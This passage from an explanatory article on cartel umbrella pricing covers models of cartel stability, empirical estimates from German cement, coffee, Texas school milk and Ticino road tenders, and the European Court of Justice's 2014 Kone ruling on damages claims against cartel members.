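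A firm that leaves might also expect others to follow. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, discuss a definition of stability under which firms are farsighted, meaning they look ahead to the cartel that will remain after all the moves. The economist Diamantoudi had applied it to identical firms. Suppose firms in the ten-firm market leave one at a time and look ahead in this way. A cartel of four would lose a member, because a firm earns more outside a cartel of three than inside a cartel of four. A cartel of five would hold, because the first firm to leave would prompt a second to go and would end up with 56.9 instead of 60.5.

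By the same reasoning, a cartel of six would shrink to five, a cartel of seven would hold, and cartels of eight or nine would shrink to seven. A firm that left the cartel of all ten could therefore expect to earn 114.9 in the end, compared with 163.6 if it stayed. Farsighted firms can sustain a cartel that covers the whole market, while firms that look only one step ahead would end up with a cartel of three.

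The result is fragile because it depends on every firm correctly predicting the whole chain of reactions. When firms differ in size, cartel membership may never settle. Bos and Harrington describe a cartel whose smallest member is about as large as the largest outsider. That member leaves, knowing that the outsider will then join to keep the price up. The new member has the same reason to leave, so the two firms can keep changing places indefinitely.

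The same problem arises before the cartel exists, because each firm in the ten-firm market would rather that three others formed it. The stability conditions determine whether a cartel would hold together once formed, but not which firms would agree to join.

### When outsiders set their own prices

In the three-firm market with differentiated products, each firm earns 22.2 without a cartel. When Firms 1 and 2 collude, they earn 23.0 each and Firm 3 earns 24.2. If Firm 3 joined, all three would charge 5 and earn 25 each. Firm 3 therefore prefers to join and has no reason to leave afterwards.

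This fits a result from Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, that when firms with differentiated products compete on price, mergers of any size are profitable, and large mergers yield higher profits than small ones. This is because outsiders respond by raising their prices too, which reinforces the merged firm's own increase.

Even if merging is profitable under price competition, an outsider may not want to join a cartel. Merging firms compare their profits with what they earned before the merger, whereas an outsider compares joining with staying outside while the cartel continues. Khan and Peeters (2025), in *Stability of multiple cartels in differentiated markets*, make the second comparison for any number of identical firms with linear demand. They find that if the products are sufficiently different and only one cartel can form,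 the only stable cartel has three members. This cartel includes every firm in a three-firm market, but in a market of seven or more, most firms stay out.

Take two markets with six firms each and no production costs. In the first, the products are weak substitutes, and each firm sells

10 − 1.5 × (its own price) + 0.1 × (the sum of its rivals' prices).

In the second, they are close substitutes, and each firm sells

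10 − 11 × (its own price) + 2 × (the sum of its rivals' prices).

A cartel of all six would charge 5 and earn 25 per firm in either market. The smaller cartels do very differently.

| Members | Weak substitutes: member | Weak substitutes: outsider | Close substitutes: member | Close substitutes: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.00 | – | 7.64 |
| 2 | 24.05 | 24.13 | 7.91 | 8.12 |
| 3 | 24.17 | 24.40 | 8.64 | 9.43 |
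| 4 | 24.36 | 24.84 | 10.20 | 12.63 |
| 5 | 24.64 | 25.49 | 13.78 | 22.45 |
| 6 | 25.00 | – | 25.00 | – |

When the firms' products are weak substitutes, a cartel of three is stable, as Khan and Peeters predict. A member earns 24.17 and would earn 24.13 if it left, while an outsider earns 24.40 and would earn 24.36 if it joined. The members' profits still rise with every firm that joins, as Deneckere and Davidson found for mergers, but the outsiders' profits rise faster.

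With close substitutes, an outsider gains by joining whatever the cartel's size, so the cartel grows until it includes all six firms. If one firm stays out, it takes so many customers that the other five cut their price from 5 to 2.14, and the outsider can charge only 1.43. With weak substitutes, the cartel of five would still charge 4.73 and the outsider 4.12. The claim that outsiders always want to join therefore holds only where one firm staying out would force the cartel to cut its price sharply.

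The margins in the weak-substitutes market are tiny, and a modest expected fine would undo the three-firm cartel. Napel and Welter calculate that making members pay damages to outsiders' customers burdens small cartels most.

Outsiders can also form their own cartel. In the weak-substitutes market, the three outsiders could do this while the original cartel continued. Each of the six firms would then earn 24.57, more than either members or outsiders earn when there is one cartel of three. A firm that left either cartel would earn 24.53, so neither would break up. Khan and Peeters find that when multiple cartels are possible, a market of five or more firms always ends up with several small ones. A customer who leaves one cartel in such a market may end up buying from another.

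### When outsiders choose how much to make

Firms that compete by choosing quantities have the weakest reasons to join. In the six-firm market from the previous section, each firm earns 900 without a cartel. If four of them collude, the cartel and the two outsiders each make 52.5 units, and the four members share a profit of 2,756, down from the 3,600 they earned in total before.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, explain this kind of loss in two steps. If the two outsiders had kept making 30 units each, the cartel would have made 75 units, charged 75 and earned 5,625, a gain of 2,025. But the outsiders respond to the cartel's restraint by raising their output to 52.5 each, which cuts the cartel's profit by 2,869.

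Salant and colleagues show that when firms are identical, costs are constant and demand is linear, a merger of fewer than 80% of the firms is always unprofitable. In a large enough industry, even a merger of 98% of the firms can be unprofitable, because the few firms left outside expand so much.

In this market, a cartel needs at least five of the six firms to raise its members' profits. With five, each member earns 980, slightly more than the original 900, and the outsider earns 4,900. But the cartel is not stable, because a member that left would earn 2,756. A firm that left a cartel of all six would likewise earn 4,900 instead of 1,837.5. At every size, some member would rather be outside, so the market returns to competition. Khan and Peeters (2024) report in *Stable cartel configurations* that, with identical products and linear demand, no cartel is stable once there are more than two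 firms. If the products are different enough, a cartel of two can survive.

The cartel loses partly because it takes the outsiders' output as given when it chooses its own. Salant and colleagues note that a merged firm that anticipated the outsiders' reaction would never lose from merging, since it could always produce what its parts made before. The cartel in the ten-firm market does anticipate the reaction, so colluding pays there at every size even though outsiders expand. A profitable cartel can still be unstable. In a cartel of nine in that market, each member earns more than twice the competitive profit, but any one of them would gain by leaving.

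### Unequal firms that meet again and again

All these models assume that firms are identical, and most assume that members charge the agreed price. In reality a member can stay in the cartel and secretly undercut it. Bos and Harrington's model allows firms to differ in size and members to cheat. As in Napel and Welter's model, one member's cheating ends the cartel for good, but there are no fines or damages and each firm has its own capacity. Members share the cartel's sales in proportion to their capacities, as the Norwegian cement cartel did.

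This rule has a convenient consequence. A large member sells more than a small one, but it also has more spare capacity to sell if it cheats, so every member needs the same degree of patience to stay loyal. The condition is

*D*(*p*) ≥ *K* − δ*C*,

where *D*(*p*) is market demand at the cartel's price, *K* is the whole industry's capacity, *C* is the cartel's capacity, and δ is again the weight that firms put on next period's profit.

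In one of their examples, scaled up by 100, eight firms with no production costs face a demand of 100 − *p*. One firm can make 40 units, five can make 20 each and two can make 10 each. The largest firm and two of the 20-unit firms form a stable cartel with a capacity of 80. The outsiders sell their full 80 units just below the cartel's price, which leaves the cartel a demand of 20 − *p* and a best price of 10. It sells only 10 units, one-eighth of what it could make, and its members keep to the agreement if the discount factor δ is at least 0.875.

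The cartel survives because it is just large enough to raise the price. If one of the 20-unit members left, the outsiders could supply all of the 100 units that buyers would want at a price of zero, and the cartel could no longer raise the price. Each of those members earns only 25, while an outsider of the same size earns 200. But a member that left would earn nothing, because its departure would end the cartel even if no one had threatened to end it.

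An outsider with 20 units of capacity would earn 80 if it joined, 40% of what it earns now. A 10-unit outsider would earn 25, a quarter of what it earns now. Bos and Harrington prove more generally that if joining is profitable for one firm, it is profitable for any larger one. A larger firm brings more capacity under the cartel's control and so raises the price further. It also gives up a smaller proportion of its sales. A small enough firm never joins, because it would hardly raise the price but would still have to cut its output.

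Bos and Harrington also prove that if firms are patient enough, there is always a stable cartel made up of the largest firms in the industry. This matches the European Commission's decisions, in which the big producers typically joined and the outsiders tended to be small. Exceptions include Powerpipe, a sizeable Swedish competitor that chose not to join the Danish cartel in district heating pipes. Other outsiders may never have had the choice. Bos and Harrington suggest that the vitamin cartels may have excluded Chinese suppliers because the European, Japanese and Korean members did not know them well enough to trust them.

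A merger can lead outsiders to join a cartel. In another of their examples, again scaled up by 100, two 40-unit firms run a cartel that charges 5, while three 20-unit firms and three 10-unit firms stay outside. If two of the 20-unit firms merge, the combined firm would earn 200 by staying out and 208 by joining, so it joins, and the price rises from 5 to 25.

The cartel could try to attract the remaining 20-unit firm with a generous share of its sales. That firm earns 500 as an outsider, so it would want about 41% of the enlarged cartel's profit of 1,225. Even then, the three 40-unit members could each earn a little more than before. But the new member would sell more than twice as much as each of the others, which are double its size. Bos and Harrington doubt that a cartel would offer this, since other small members would ask for the same terms. They cite research by Levenstein and Suslow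 in which about a quarter of cartel episodes ended because of bargaining problems, far more than ended because of secret cheating.

Sharing rules therefore help to explain why a cartel leaves firms out even when everyone in the industry could gain from bringing them in.

### Undercutting the cartel and fighting it

An outsider that charges slightly less than the cartel is free-riding, though it can look as if it is fighting the cartel. The outsider's profit depends on the cartel keeping its price up. The outsiders in Bos and Harrington's model already sell everything they can make just below the cartel's price, so a deeper cut would only reduce their revenue. Firm 3 in the three-firm market also undercuts the cartel, but still charges more than it would without one.

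Fighting in the stronger sense means trying to end the cartel, either by driving the price back to its competitive level or by exposing the agreement to the authorities. The table compares one outsider's profit if it stays outside, if it joins and if the cartel ends. Profits are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Market | Existing cartel | Stay outside | Join | Cartel ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
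| Ten identical firms, rising costs | 3 firms | 56.9 | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| Ten identical firms, rising costs | 9 firms | 261.2 | 163.6 | 50.0 |
| Three firms setting prices | 2 firms | 24.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| Six firms setting prices, weak substitutes | 3 firms | 24.40 | 24.36 | 24.00 |
| Six firms setting prices, close substitutes | 5 firms | 22.4 | 25.0 | 7.6 |
| Six firms choosing quantities | 5 firms | 4,900 | 1,837.5 | 900 |
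| Unequal firms, outsider with 20 units of capacity | 3 firms with 80 units | 200 | 80 | 0 |

An outsider does better by staying out than by joining in some markets but not in others, and it always does worst if the cartel ends. An outsider that reported the three-firm cartel in the first row would lose 6.9 for each period the cartel would otherwise have lasted.

Driving the price down would cost an outsider even more. If that cartel kept its output at 24 units, a single outsider would have to make 16 units instead of 10.67 to bring the price back to 10. Its last unit would cost 16 to make and sell for 10, and its profit would fall to 32. The other outsiders and the cartel's former customers would bear none of this loss, although the customers would benefit from the lower price.

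Outsiders have no reason to expose a cartel in any of these models. A real outsider might have one if it also buys from the cartel, or if the cartel is trying to force it out of business. A member can have a stronger motive than an outsider, because it faces fines if someone else reports first. Napel and Welter mention that a member that cheats may also apply for leniency, which can free it from fines.

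Outsiders can still drive down a cartel's price without meaning to. In the eight-firm example, if one 10-unit outsider added 5 units of capacity at no cost, the cartel would cut its price from 10 to 7.50, and the outsider would earn 112.5 instead of 100. If both 10-unit outsiders did this, the price would fall to 5 and each would earn only 75. A 20-unit outsider would not expand, because it would lose more from the lower price than it gained from the extra sales.

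The members of the vitamin B1 cartel held 70% of the world market when they began to collude. Chinese suppliers outside the cartel increased their output, and within three years the members' share had fallen to 52%.

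## Evidence from detected cartels and rigged tenders

In the economic models, outsiders match anything from none of a cartel's price increase to all of it. Measuring the effect in a real market requires estimating what the outsiders would have charged without the cartel, and few economists have tried. Studies of German cement, German coffee and school milk in Texas all find that outsiders charged more while the cartels lasted. Their estimates of the increase range from under 2% to more than 25%, partly because their methods differ.

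### Estimating the price without the cartel

The simplest method compares an outsider's prices during the cartel with its prices after the cartel ended or before it began. Prices also move with costs and demand, so economists usually fit an equation such as

price = *a* + *b* × cartel + *c* × cost + *d* × demand,

where "cartel" equals 1 while the cartel operated and 0 at other times. If the equation includes everything else that mattered, *b* is the umbrella effect. Economists call this the dummy-variable method. In its basic form it assumes that the cartel added a fixed amount to the price and did not change how prices respond to costs.

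A cartel may well change that response, for instance by using a rise in the price of raw materials as the signal for its members to raise prices together. An economist who suspects this can fit the equation to the competitive years only, then put in the costs of the cartel years to predict the competitive price for each month or quarter. This method, known as backcasting, estimates the effect as the gap between the actual price and the predicted one.

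Neither method can separate the effect of the cartel's end from the effects of other changes at the same time, unless the equation includes them. Comparison with a market that had no cartel can help. Suppose an outsider's price falls from 110 to 95 when a cartel ends, while the price of the same product in a neighbouring country without a cartel falls from 100 to 95. Something other than the cartel probably lowered both prices by 5, which leaves 10 for the umbrella effect. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, works if prices in the two markets would otherwise have moved together and the cartel did not also raise prices in the neighbouring country.

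The rules of a sealed-bid tender are simple enough to model directly. Economists can work out firms' costs from bids made under competition, then simulate how the same firms would bid with and without a cartel. The results depend on the model as well as the data.

Outsiders in the cartel's own market are a poor benchmark for estimating the overcharge because their prices rise too, as in the escalator example. If the cartel raised its price by *m* and outsiders raised theirs by a share *s* of that, comparing the two groups would give an overcharge of only *m*(1 − *s*).

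### German cement

German cement producers divided their home market by quotas from at least the early 1990s. In February 2002 one of them, Readymix, began supplying its concrete subsidiaries with its own cement instead of other members'. The others treated this as a breach, and the agreement broke down. Investigators raided 30 cement companies that July.

In *The Impact of Cartelization on Pricing Dynamics* (2011), Hüschelrath and Veith studied about 340,000 transactions from 36 cement customers. The data came from Cartel Damage Claims, a company that buys customers' claims against cartels and sues on them. Hüschelrath and Veith kept only the most common type of cement and averaged the invoices by month, which left 14,024 observations, about half of them from firms outside the cartel. They used the dummy-variable method and controlled for region, cement strength, the customer's annual purchases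 and the concrete industry's output.

Outsiders' net prices (after rebates) were EUR 15.91 a ton higher during the cartel than after it, with a standard error of 1.45 and a plausible range of about 13 to 19. The difference is about 27% of the average net price across all sellers after the cartel ended, which was EUR 58.51. Cartel members charged EUR 15.94 more during the cartel, almost the same amount as outsiders.

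These results show that outsiders' prices can be a very misleading benchmark. Adjusted for region and cement strength, members' net prices during the cartel were EUR 1.68 lower than outsiders', a gap too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Comparing the two groups would therefore have shown no overcharge.

List prices, which exclude rebates, are misleading in another way. Outsiders' list prices were EUR 19.26 higher during the cartel, and members' only EUR 9.08 higher. Members kept their list prices up after the breakdown and competed through rebates, and the average rebate across the market rose from about 20% of the list price to nearly 40% by the end of 2003. Hüschelrath and Veith suggest that members may have kept list prices up because these feed the official price index, and a court that used the index to measure competitive prices would underestimate the damage.

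The estimate depends on the assumption that prices after February 2002 were competitive. The cartel's members argued in court that a price war had pushed prices below the competitive level. The outsiders' average net price had dropped to about EUR 40 a ton by December 2003, and the official index rose substantially after the cement company Cemex took over Readymix in 2004. If normal competition would have produced a price EUR 5 above the average after the breakdown, the umbrella effect falls from about EUR 16 to EUR 11 a ton. The standard error does not reflect this uncertainty, because it measures only the precision of the estimated difference between the two periods. Hüschelrath and Veith did not estimate a counterfactual price, and they conclude only that the outsiders probably profited.

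The error could also be in the opposite direction. In a model by Harrington, former cartel members keep their prices above the competitive level while customers are suing them, because a high price after the cartel makes the overcharge look smaller. Outsiders would then have reason to keep their prices high. But in cement, net prices fell so far and so fast that a price war seems the bigger risk.

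Some firms counted as outsiders may also have been working with the cartel. In separate work on the same cartel, Harrington, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger found that it limited cement imports from Eastern Europe by sharing its profits with the German importers. If the data count any such importer as an outsider, its customers were more like the cartel's own customers.

### Store-brand coffee

Germany's four major makers of branded ground coffee colluded from at least 2000 until the competition authority raided them in July 2008. Store brands, about a quarter of the market, came mostly from specialised roasters outside the cartel, and some retailers had their own roasting plants. Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann argue that the wholesale cost of store brands therefore probably did not rise, so any umbrella effect would have come from the retailers' pricing.

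The study used households' recorded purchases of 500-gram packs of coffee at the five leading retail groups from 2002 to 2012. For each combination of brand, mildness and retailer, it estimated how the shelf price followed the world price of coffee beans in 2009–2012, then used that relationship to predict the competitive price for 2002–2008. Store brands were 20.3% more expensive than predicted. The overcharge on the six national brands ranged from 15.0% to 32.8%.

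By this estimate, shoppers overpaid about EUR 1.09 billion, a third of it (EUR 365 million) on store brands. About two-thirds of the store-brand overpayment went to hard discounters. Some of these stocked no national brands, so they paid the cartel nothing but still charged higher prices.

Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann call the estimate illustrative. They had no wholesale prices, and they publish neither the underlying regressions nor standard errors. They also could not check the estimate against years before the cartel, because the cartel was already running when their data begin.

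The weakest point is that beans are the main cost in the equation. If retailers cut their coffee margins after 2008 for reasons unrelated to the cartel, the equation would count that cut as an overcharge on every pack sold before then, whether cartel brand or store brand. Using store brands as the comparison would remove this error, but also any real umbrella effect. The brand with a 28.0% overcharge would then show only 6.4%, because 1.280 divided by 1.203 is 1.064, and the brand at 15.0% would show a price cut of about 4%. German prices alone cannot show whether store brands rose under the cartel's umbrella or retailers later cut their margins, but coffee prices from a similar country without a cartel might.

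### How an outsider bids against a rigged tender

When buyers award contracts by tender, the rules of the tender affect whether a cartel changes what outsiders charge. In a first-price sealed-bid tender, each firm submits one secret bid, the lowest wins, and the buyer pays that amount. A firm that bids with a larger margin earns more if it wins but wins less often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms compete for a contract. Each knows its own cost, and knows only that each rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100. In equilibrium the rivals' bids are spread evenly between 66.67 and 100, so the chance that a given rival bids above *b* is (100 − *b*)/33.33. A firm with a cost of 70 has to beat both rivals, and its expected profit is

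(*b* − 70) × [(100 − *b*)/33.33]².

This is highest when it bids 80.

Now the two rivals form a cartel and draw lots, and only the winner bids seriously. The outsider has one rival to beat, so the formula no longer has a square. Its best bid rises to 85.

If the cartel sends whichever member has the lower cost, the outsider gains much less. It still faces the stronger of its two rivals, and its best bid is about 81. That is higher than under competition only because the cartel's bidder no longer has to beat its partner and so asks for more. A member with a cost of 70 bids about 84.5, compared with 80 under competition. An outsider with a cost of 75 would underbid that member and win the contract despite its higher cost.

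Caoui (2021) points out in *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging* that an outsider can arrive at these bids knowing only how low the best competing bid tends to be, which it can learn from published results. Asker and colleagues expect umbrella effects to be more likely where the same firms meet often, where buyers announce every bid and bidder, and where buyers take no steps against high bids, such as inviting new firms to bid.

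In a second-price tender, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. A firm can do no better than bid its own cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid. An outsider therefore bids the same whether or not its rivals have formed a cartel. The same is true in an open auction, where the price falls until only one firm is willing to continue.

For this reason Asker and colleagues conclude that second-price tenders do not lend themselves to umbrella damages. Suppose the outsider's cost is 50 and the two cartel members' costs are 60 and 80. The outsider wins and is paid 60, and it is still paid 60 if the member with the cost of 80 stands aside. This result requires the cartel to send its lowest-cost member. If it sent the member with the cost of 80 instead, the outsider would still bid 50 but would be paid 80, so the buyer would overpay by 20.

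Asker and colleagues mention only one real case, a ring of stamp dealers bidding at open auctions in New York, in which outsiders' purchases showed no umbrella damages. According to Caoui, the seller sometimes gained because the ring bid too much.

Umbrella pricing complicates the choice between sealed bids and open auctions. Economists often recommend sealed bids because they are harder to rig. In a first-price tender, the designated loser can secretly underbid its partner, whereas in an open auction the partner sees the lower bid and can respond at once. But when firms do rig sealed bids, the buyer may also overpay on the contracts that outsiders win.

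### School milk in Texas

Caoui's study of school milk auctions in Texas gives the most detailed estimate of umbrella pricing in tenders. Nine dairies accused of rigging school milk contracts around Dallas and Fort Worth settled with the state in 1992 and 1993. According to the indictments, the collusion went back to at least 1967. The Department of Justice had collected bids from the Dallas area and from two areas where it found no cartel, Waco and San Antonio. Caoui used 3,493 bids from 1,034 auctions held between 1980 and 1992.

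The outsider was Pure Milk, a dairy based in Waco. It bid mostly near home but also went after some larger contracts in cartel territory. The data include 31 of these bids, 9 of which won. Caoui compared them with Pure Milk's bids elsewhere, allowing for the year, the size and terms of the contract, the number of bidders and the distance from the dairy's plant. Pure Milk bid 6.2% higher against the cartel, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A second estimate, which paired each bid it made against the cartel with four similar bids elsewhere, was 6.8%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

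That comparison cannot show how much the cartel itself overcharged, or what would have happened if its members had competed, so Caoui also built a simulation. The first step recovers each firm's cost from its bids in competitive auctions. If a firm has two rivals, its cost is

*c* = *b* − [1 − *G*(*b*)] / [2*g*(*b*)],

where *G*(*b*) is the share of bids below *b* and *g*(*b*) measures how closely bids cluster around *b*. In the invented tender above, 60% of bids are higher than 80 and *g* is 0.03, so a bid of 80 implies a cost of 80 − 0.6/0.06 = 70, as it should.

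Caoui then drew costs at random for 5,000 auctions and calculated the bids with and without a cartel. Nobody knows how the Texas cartel chose its bidder, so he simulated the two extremes from the example, in which the cartel picks either its lowest-cost member or a random one. Later versions of the simulation let firms differ in size and distance from the schools and decide whether to bid.

| Version of the simulation | Overcharge when the cartel wins | Overcharge when the outsider wins |
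|---|---|---|
| Three similar bidders, cartel sends its lowest-cost member | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Three similar bidders, cartel sends a random member | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Firms differ in size and distance | 3.4% to 7.7% | 1.7% to 6.9% |
| Firms differ and choose whether to bid | 1.8% to 4.9% | −0.9% to 3.1% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover twelve combinations of bidders, all with a cartel that sends its lowest-cost member to bid. From the first row, Caoui calculates that the damage on a contract won by the outsider is at least 35% of the damage on one won by the cartel. In 1982 dollars, the overcharge per contract was about $700 for the outsider and $1,950 for the cartel. The 90% confidence interval for the outsider's 1.6% is wide (1.1% to 6.7%), so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two ways the cartel used to choose its bidder. Caoui interprets the full results as evidence that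 the cartel was fairly good, though not perfect, at choosing its lowest-cost member.

Some contracts also went to a firm that did not have the lowest cost, as in the example where an outsider with a cost of 75 beats a cartel member with a cost of 70. Caoui estimates that this raised the winner's cost by 5.9%, with an interval of 1.5% to 12.7%.

The last row of the table weakens the claim that the outsider's overcharge is at least 35% of the cartel's. Without a cartel, Pure Milk might not have travelled to Dallas to bid, and some of the cartel's members might have stayed away too. With fewer bidders, the competitive price would have been higher, so the measured overcharges fall by 55% on average. In two of the twelve combinations the umbrella effect is negative, so schools that bought from the outsider paid less than they would have under competition. In half of the twelve it is less than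 a third of the cartel's overcharge. Caoui still regards the effect as significant, which is fair for auctions with four or five potential bidders, where it is between 0.6% and 3.1%.

The simulation also assumes that the Waco and San Antonio auctions were competitive. Prosecutors found no cartel there, and Caoui's statistical tests support the assumption. But about three-quarters of the bids in those auctions (842 of 1,136) came from dairies that were rigging contracts around Dallas. If these dairies competed less fiercely there because they were colluding near Dallas, the estimated competitive prices are too high and both estimated overcharges are too low.

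Caoui argues that estimating the outsider's response matters even when measuring harm only to the cartel's direct customers. When an outsider raises its bids, the cartel can raise its own further, and an analyst who assumed the outsider's bids hadn't changed would miss that increase. He cites simulations by Gabrielli and Willington in which ignoring the response can substantially underestimate the damages.

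### Engineers' estimates in Ticino

Public buyers often check bids against their own engineers' estimates. A cartel can distort these estimates too, as road building in the Swiss canton of Ticino shows. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, analysed 183 road tenders from January 1999 to March 2005, when nearly every road builder in the canton belonged to a cartel, and 40 from the year after it collapsed.

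During the cartel the lowest bids matched or exceeded the engineers' estimates, but after March 2005 they were about 30 percentage points below them. The engineers had based their estimates on prices the cartel had set, so a bid in line with the estimate looked reasonable.

For a road estimated at 100, the cartel's winning bid was about 100 and the later competitive bid about 70, an overcharge of roughly 43%. An official who compared the cartel's bid with the estimate would not have detected the overcharge. Imhof and colleagues put the average overcharge at 45% or more, using methods that also allow for differences between contracts. As with cement, the figure relies on prices from just after the cartel broke down, here a single year of tenders, and a price war in that year would exaggerate it.

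The Ticino study does not measure an umbrella effect because there were hardly any firms outside the cartel. The cartel's members owned most of the canton's asphalt supply, and their written agreement banned them from selling asphalt to other firms. But the same problem would arise in a market with outsiders. If an outsider's bid rose with the cartel's, it would also look normal next to the estimate, and an umbrella purchaser who relied on the estimate would conclude that it had not overpaid.

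Statistical tests for collusion can also miss a cartel like this one. It gave contracts mainly to firms that were close to the site or had little other work, much as competition would, and the losing firms' bids also followed their costs. Imhof and colleagues report that cost-based tests often classified these bids as competitive. A researcher looking for a cartel-free comparison market could likewise choose a rigged one by mistake.

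### Where the estimates agree and differ

The cement, coffee and milk cases fit the prediction that outsiders raise their prices, except for the two negative results in Caoui's simulation. The cement case also fits the prediction that outsiders match the whole increase when products are nearly identical and the market sets one price. Caoui's estimates fit the theory of sealed bids, in which an outsider gains little from a cartel that always chooses its lowest-cost member to bid.

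Coffee fits the standard model of price-setting firms less well. With linear demand, outsiders in that model raise their prices by less than half as much as the cartel. The store brands' increase of 20.3% is well over half that of every national brand. Store brands are cheaper, so their increase relative to the national brands' was smaller in cents per pack than in percent, which explains part of the mismatch. Retailers may also have stronger reasons to raise store-brand prices than the model allows for. A general fall in coffee margins after 2008 would explain the rest without any umbrella effect.

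The studies also differ in method, which may explain some of the difference in size. The largest estimates, for cement and coffee, come from comparing one market before and after a cartel ended, so they would include the effect of a price war or any other change at that time. The smaller estimates for milk come from comparing places, and would be too low if the cartel softened competition in the comparison areas. Nobody has applied both methods to the same outsiders, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 27% and 6% reflects differences between the markets. A claimant would have little basis for applying either figure to another industry. As of 2023, Asker and colleagues knew of no rigorous calculation of umbrella damages that a court had accepted.

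All these cartels were also caught, and caught cartels may not be typical. Hüschelrath and Veith cite two studies that put the chance of detection at about 13% to 15% a year. At 15%, a cartel that lasts ten years has an 80% chance of being caught and one that lasts three years has a 39% chance, so long-lived cartels are overrepresented in the data. The coffee cartel lasted at least eight years, the cement cartel about ten and the Texas milk cartel more than twenty. Firms outside a short-lived cartel have less time to notice that they can charge more, so they probably raise their prices less.

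Detected cartels may also have charged more than undetected ones. Block and colleagues, in an early model summarised by Hüschelrath and Veith, assume that a larger mark-up makes an investigation more likely, which gives a cautious cartel a reason to hold its price down. If so, undetected cartels cause smaller umbrella effects than the ones economists can study. But detection does not always depend on price. A member exposed the cement cartel, a whistleblower exposed the coffee cartel, and the Ticino cartel overcharged by 45% for six years.

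The studies also leave out the outsiders that cartels drove away. In Montreal, an asphalt cartel used threats and intimidation to keep other firms out of tenders, and in Ticino the ban on selling asphalt also kept them out. Buyers in those markets had almost no one else to buy from, so the harm fell on the cartels' own customers.

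## The Kone ruling and European courts since 2014

The dispute in the Austrian courts was over whether ÖBB could claim at all. The first court dismissed the claim, but the appeal court decided in the railway's favour. The lift manufacturers then appealed to the Oberster Gerichtshof, Austria's highest civil court, which in October 2012 asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law required Austria to allow such claims.

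### Why Austrian law barred the claim

The manufacturers had been dividing up the market for lifts and escalators in many EU countries since at least the 1980s. In February 2007 the European Commission imposed fines of EUR 992 million, a record at the time according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-557/12, KONE*. That decision covered Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Austria's antitrust court dealt with the Austrian cartel separately and in December 2007 fined Kone, Otis, Schindler and two other companies. ThyssenKrupp was not part of that case because it had given evidence to qualify for leniency.

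The fines confirmed that the cartel had existed, but they did not settle whether ÖBB could sue over purchases from firms outside it. Under the Austrian rule of adequate causation, a person who causes harm must pay for consequences they could foresee in general terms, even accidental ones, but not for atypical ones. The Austrian courts reasoned that a firm outside the cartel sets its price based on its own business considerations, many of them unrelated to the cartel. They therefore saw its customer's loss as a side effect of that firm's independent decision.

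ÖBB faced a further obstacle because its loss was purely financial. When the parties have no contract, Austrian law generally compensates such a loss only if the defendant broke a rule meant to protect the person who suffered it. The Austrian court reasoned that a cartel aims to injure its members' customers, so the rule did not protect a customer of an outsider. Either argument was enough to defeat the claim, however strong ÖBB's evidence of an overcharge.

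Scholars in Germany and Austria disagreed over whether EU law required a different result. The Austrian court therefore asked whether Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits cartels, entitles anyone to damages from a cartel's members when a firm outside the cartel has taken advantage of the raised market price to charge more.

### How the Court reached its answer

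Advocate General Kokott published her Opinion on 30 January 2014. According to Competition Policy International's *Advocate General Opens Door to Umbrella Claims in Cartel Damages Cases*, she treated whether cartel members can be liable for umbrella pricing as a question of EU law that national legal systems could not answer as they liked. Constantine Cannon's *Umbrella Liability For Price Fixing* quotes her as requiring a "sufficiently direct causal link" between the cartel and the loss.

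LexGO's *Advocate General advised European Court of Justice to allow umbrella claims* describes Kokott's two-part test for that link. The cartel members must have been able to foresee the loss, and compensating it must fit the aims of the rule they broke. Kokott thought umbrella losses could meet both conditions, because outsiders ordinarily follow a higher market price and the prohibition of cartels is meant to protect competition in the market as a whole. A national court would still need to make a "comprehensive assessment of all the relevant circumstances" to decide whether a particular cartel had produced an umbrella effect.

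The European Court of Justice gave its judgment on 5 June, starting from the right to compensation it had developed in two earlier cases. In *Courage and Crehan* (2001) it held that the prohibition of cartels would lose much of its practical effect if individuals could not claim damages for conduct that restricts competition. In *Manfredi* (2006) it added that any person may claim if the prohibited agreement caused the harm. Crehan was a pub tenant challenging his own beer contract, and Manfredi had bought car insurance from a company accused of colluding, so neither case involved a purchase from a firm outside the agreement at issue.

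EU law left the detailed rules for such claims, including what counts as a causal link, to the member states. But the Court had long required national rules to treat claims under EU law no less favourably than similar domestic ones. The rules also must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise an EU right (the principle of effectiveness). In competition cases, the Court added, national rules on causation must also take account of the purpose of Article 101, which is to ensure undistorted competition and the prices that result from it.

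Schindler also argued that the cartel did not cause the outsider's free decision. The Court replied that even an independent decision can rest on a price that the cartel has distorted. The outsider in the escalator example bid 112 freely, but only because it expected high bids from the cartel. The cartel's price therefore affects the buyer through the outsider's choice, and it would be odd to treat that choice as breaking the causal link between the cartel and the buyer's loss.

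The Court therefore concluded that a country may not require a direct causal link regardless of the circumstances, thereby excluding everyone who had no contract with a cartel member. The Court did not separately discuss the Austrian argument about whom the rule protects, but its reference to undistorted prices also answers that argument, because if Article 101 protects prices formed by free competition, it protects every buyer who pays them.

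### What the Court held

The Austrian court had asked whether EU law requires member states to allow claims for umbrella losses. The European Court of Justice narrowed the question. In its formal ruling, it held only that Article 101 precludes national law that "categorically excludes, for legal reasons" the liability of cartel members for losses caused when an outsider raised its prices because of the cartel.

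Under the Court's reasoning, a claimant must establish that the cartel was liable, in the circumstances of the case and given the specific features of the market, to lead independent outsiders to raise their prices, and that the cartel's members could not ignore those circumstances and features. The Court mentioned the nature of the goods and the share of the market that the cartel covered as relevant factors. Its wording concerns what members could be expected to take into account, so a claimant presumably need not prove that any executive had outsiders' customers in mind.

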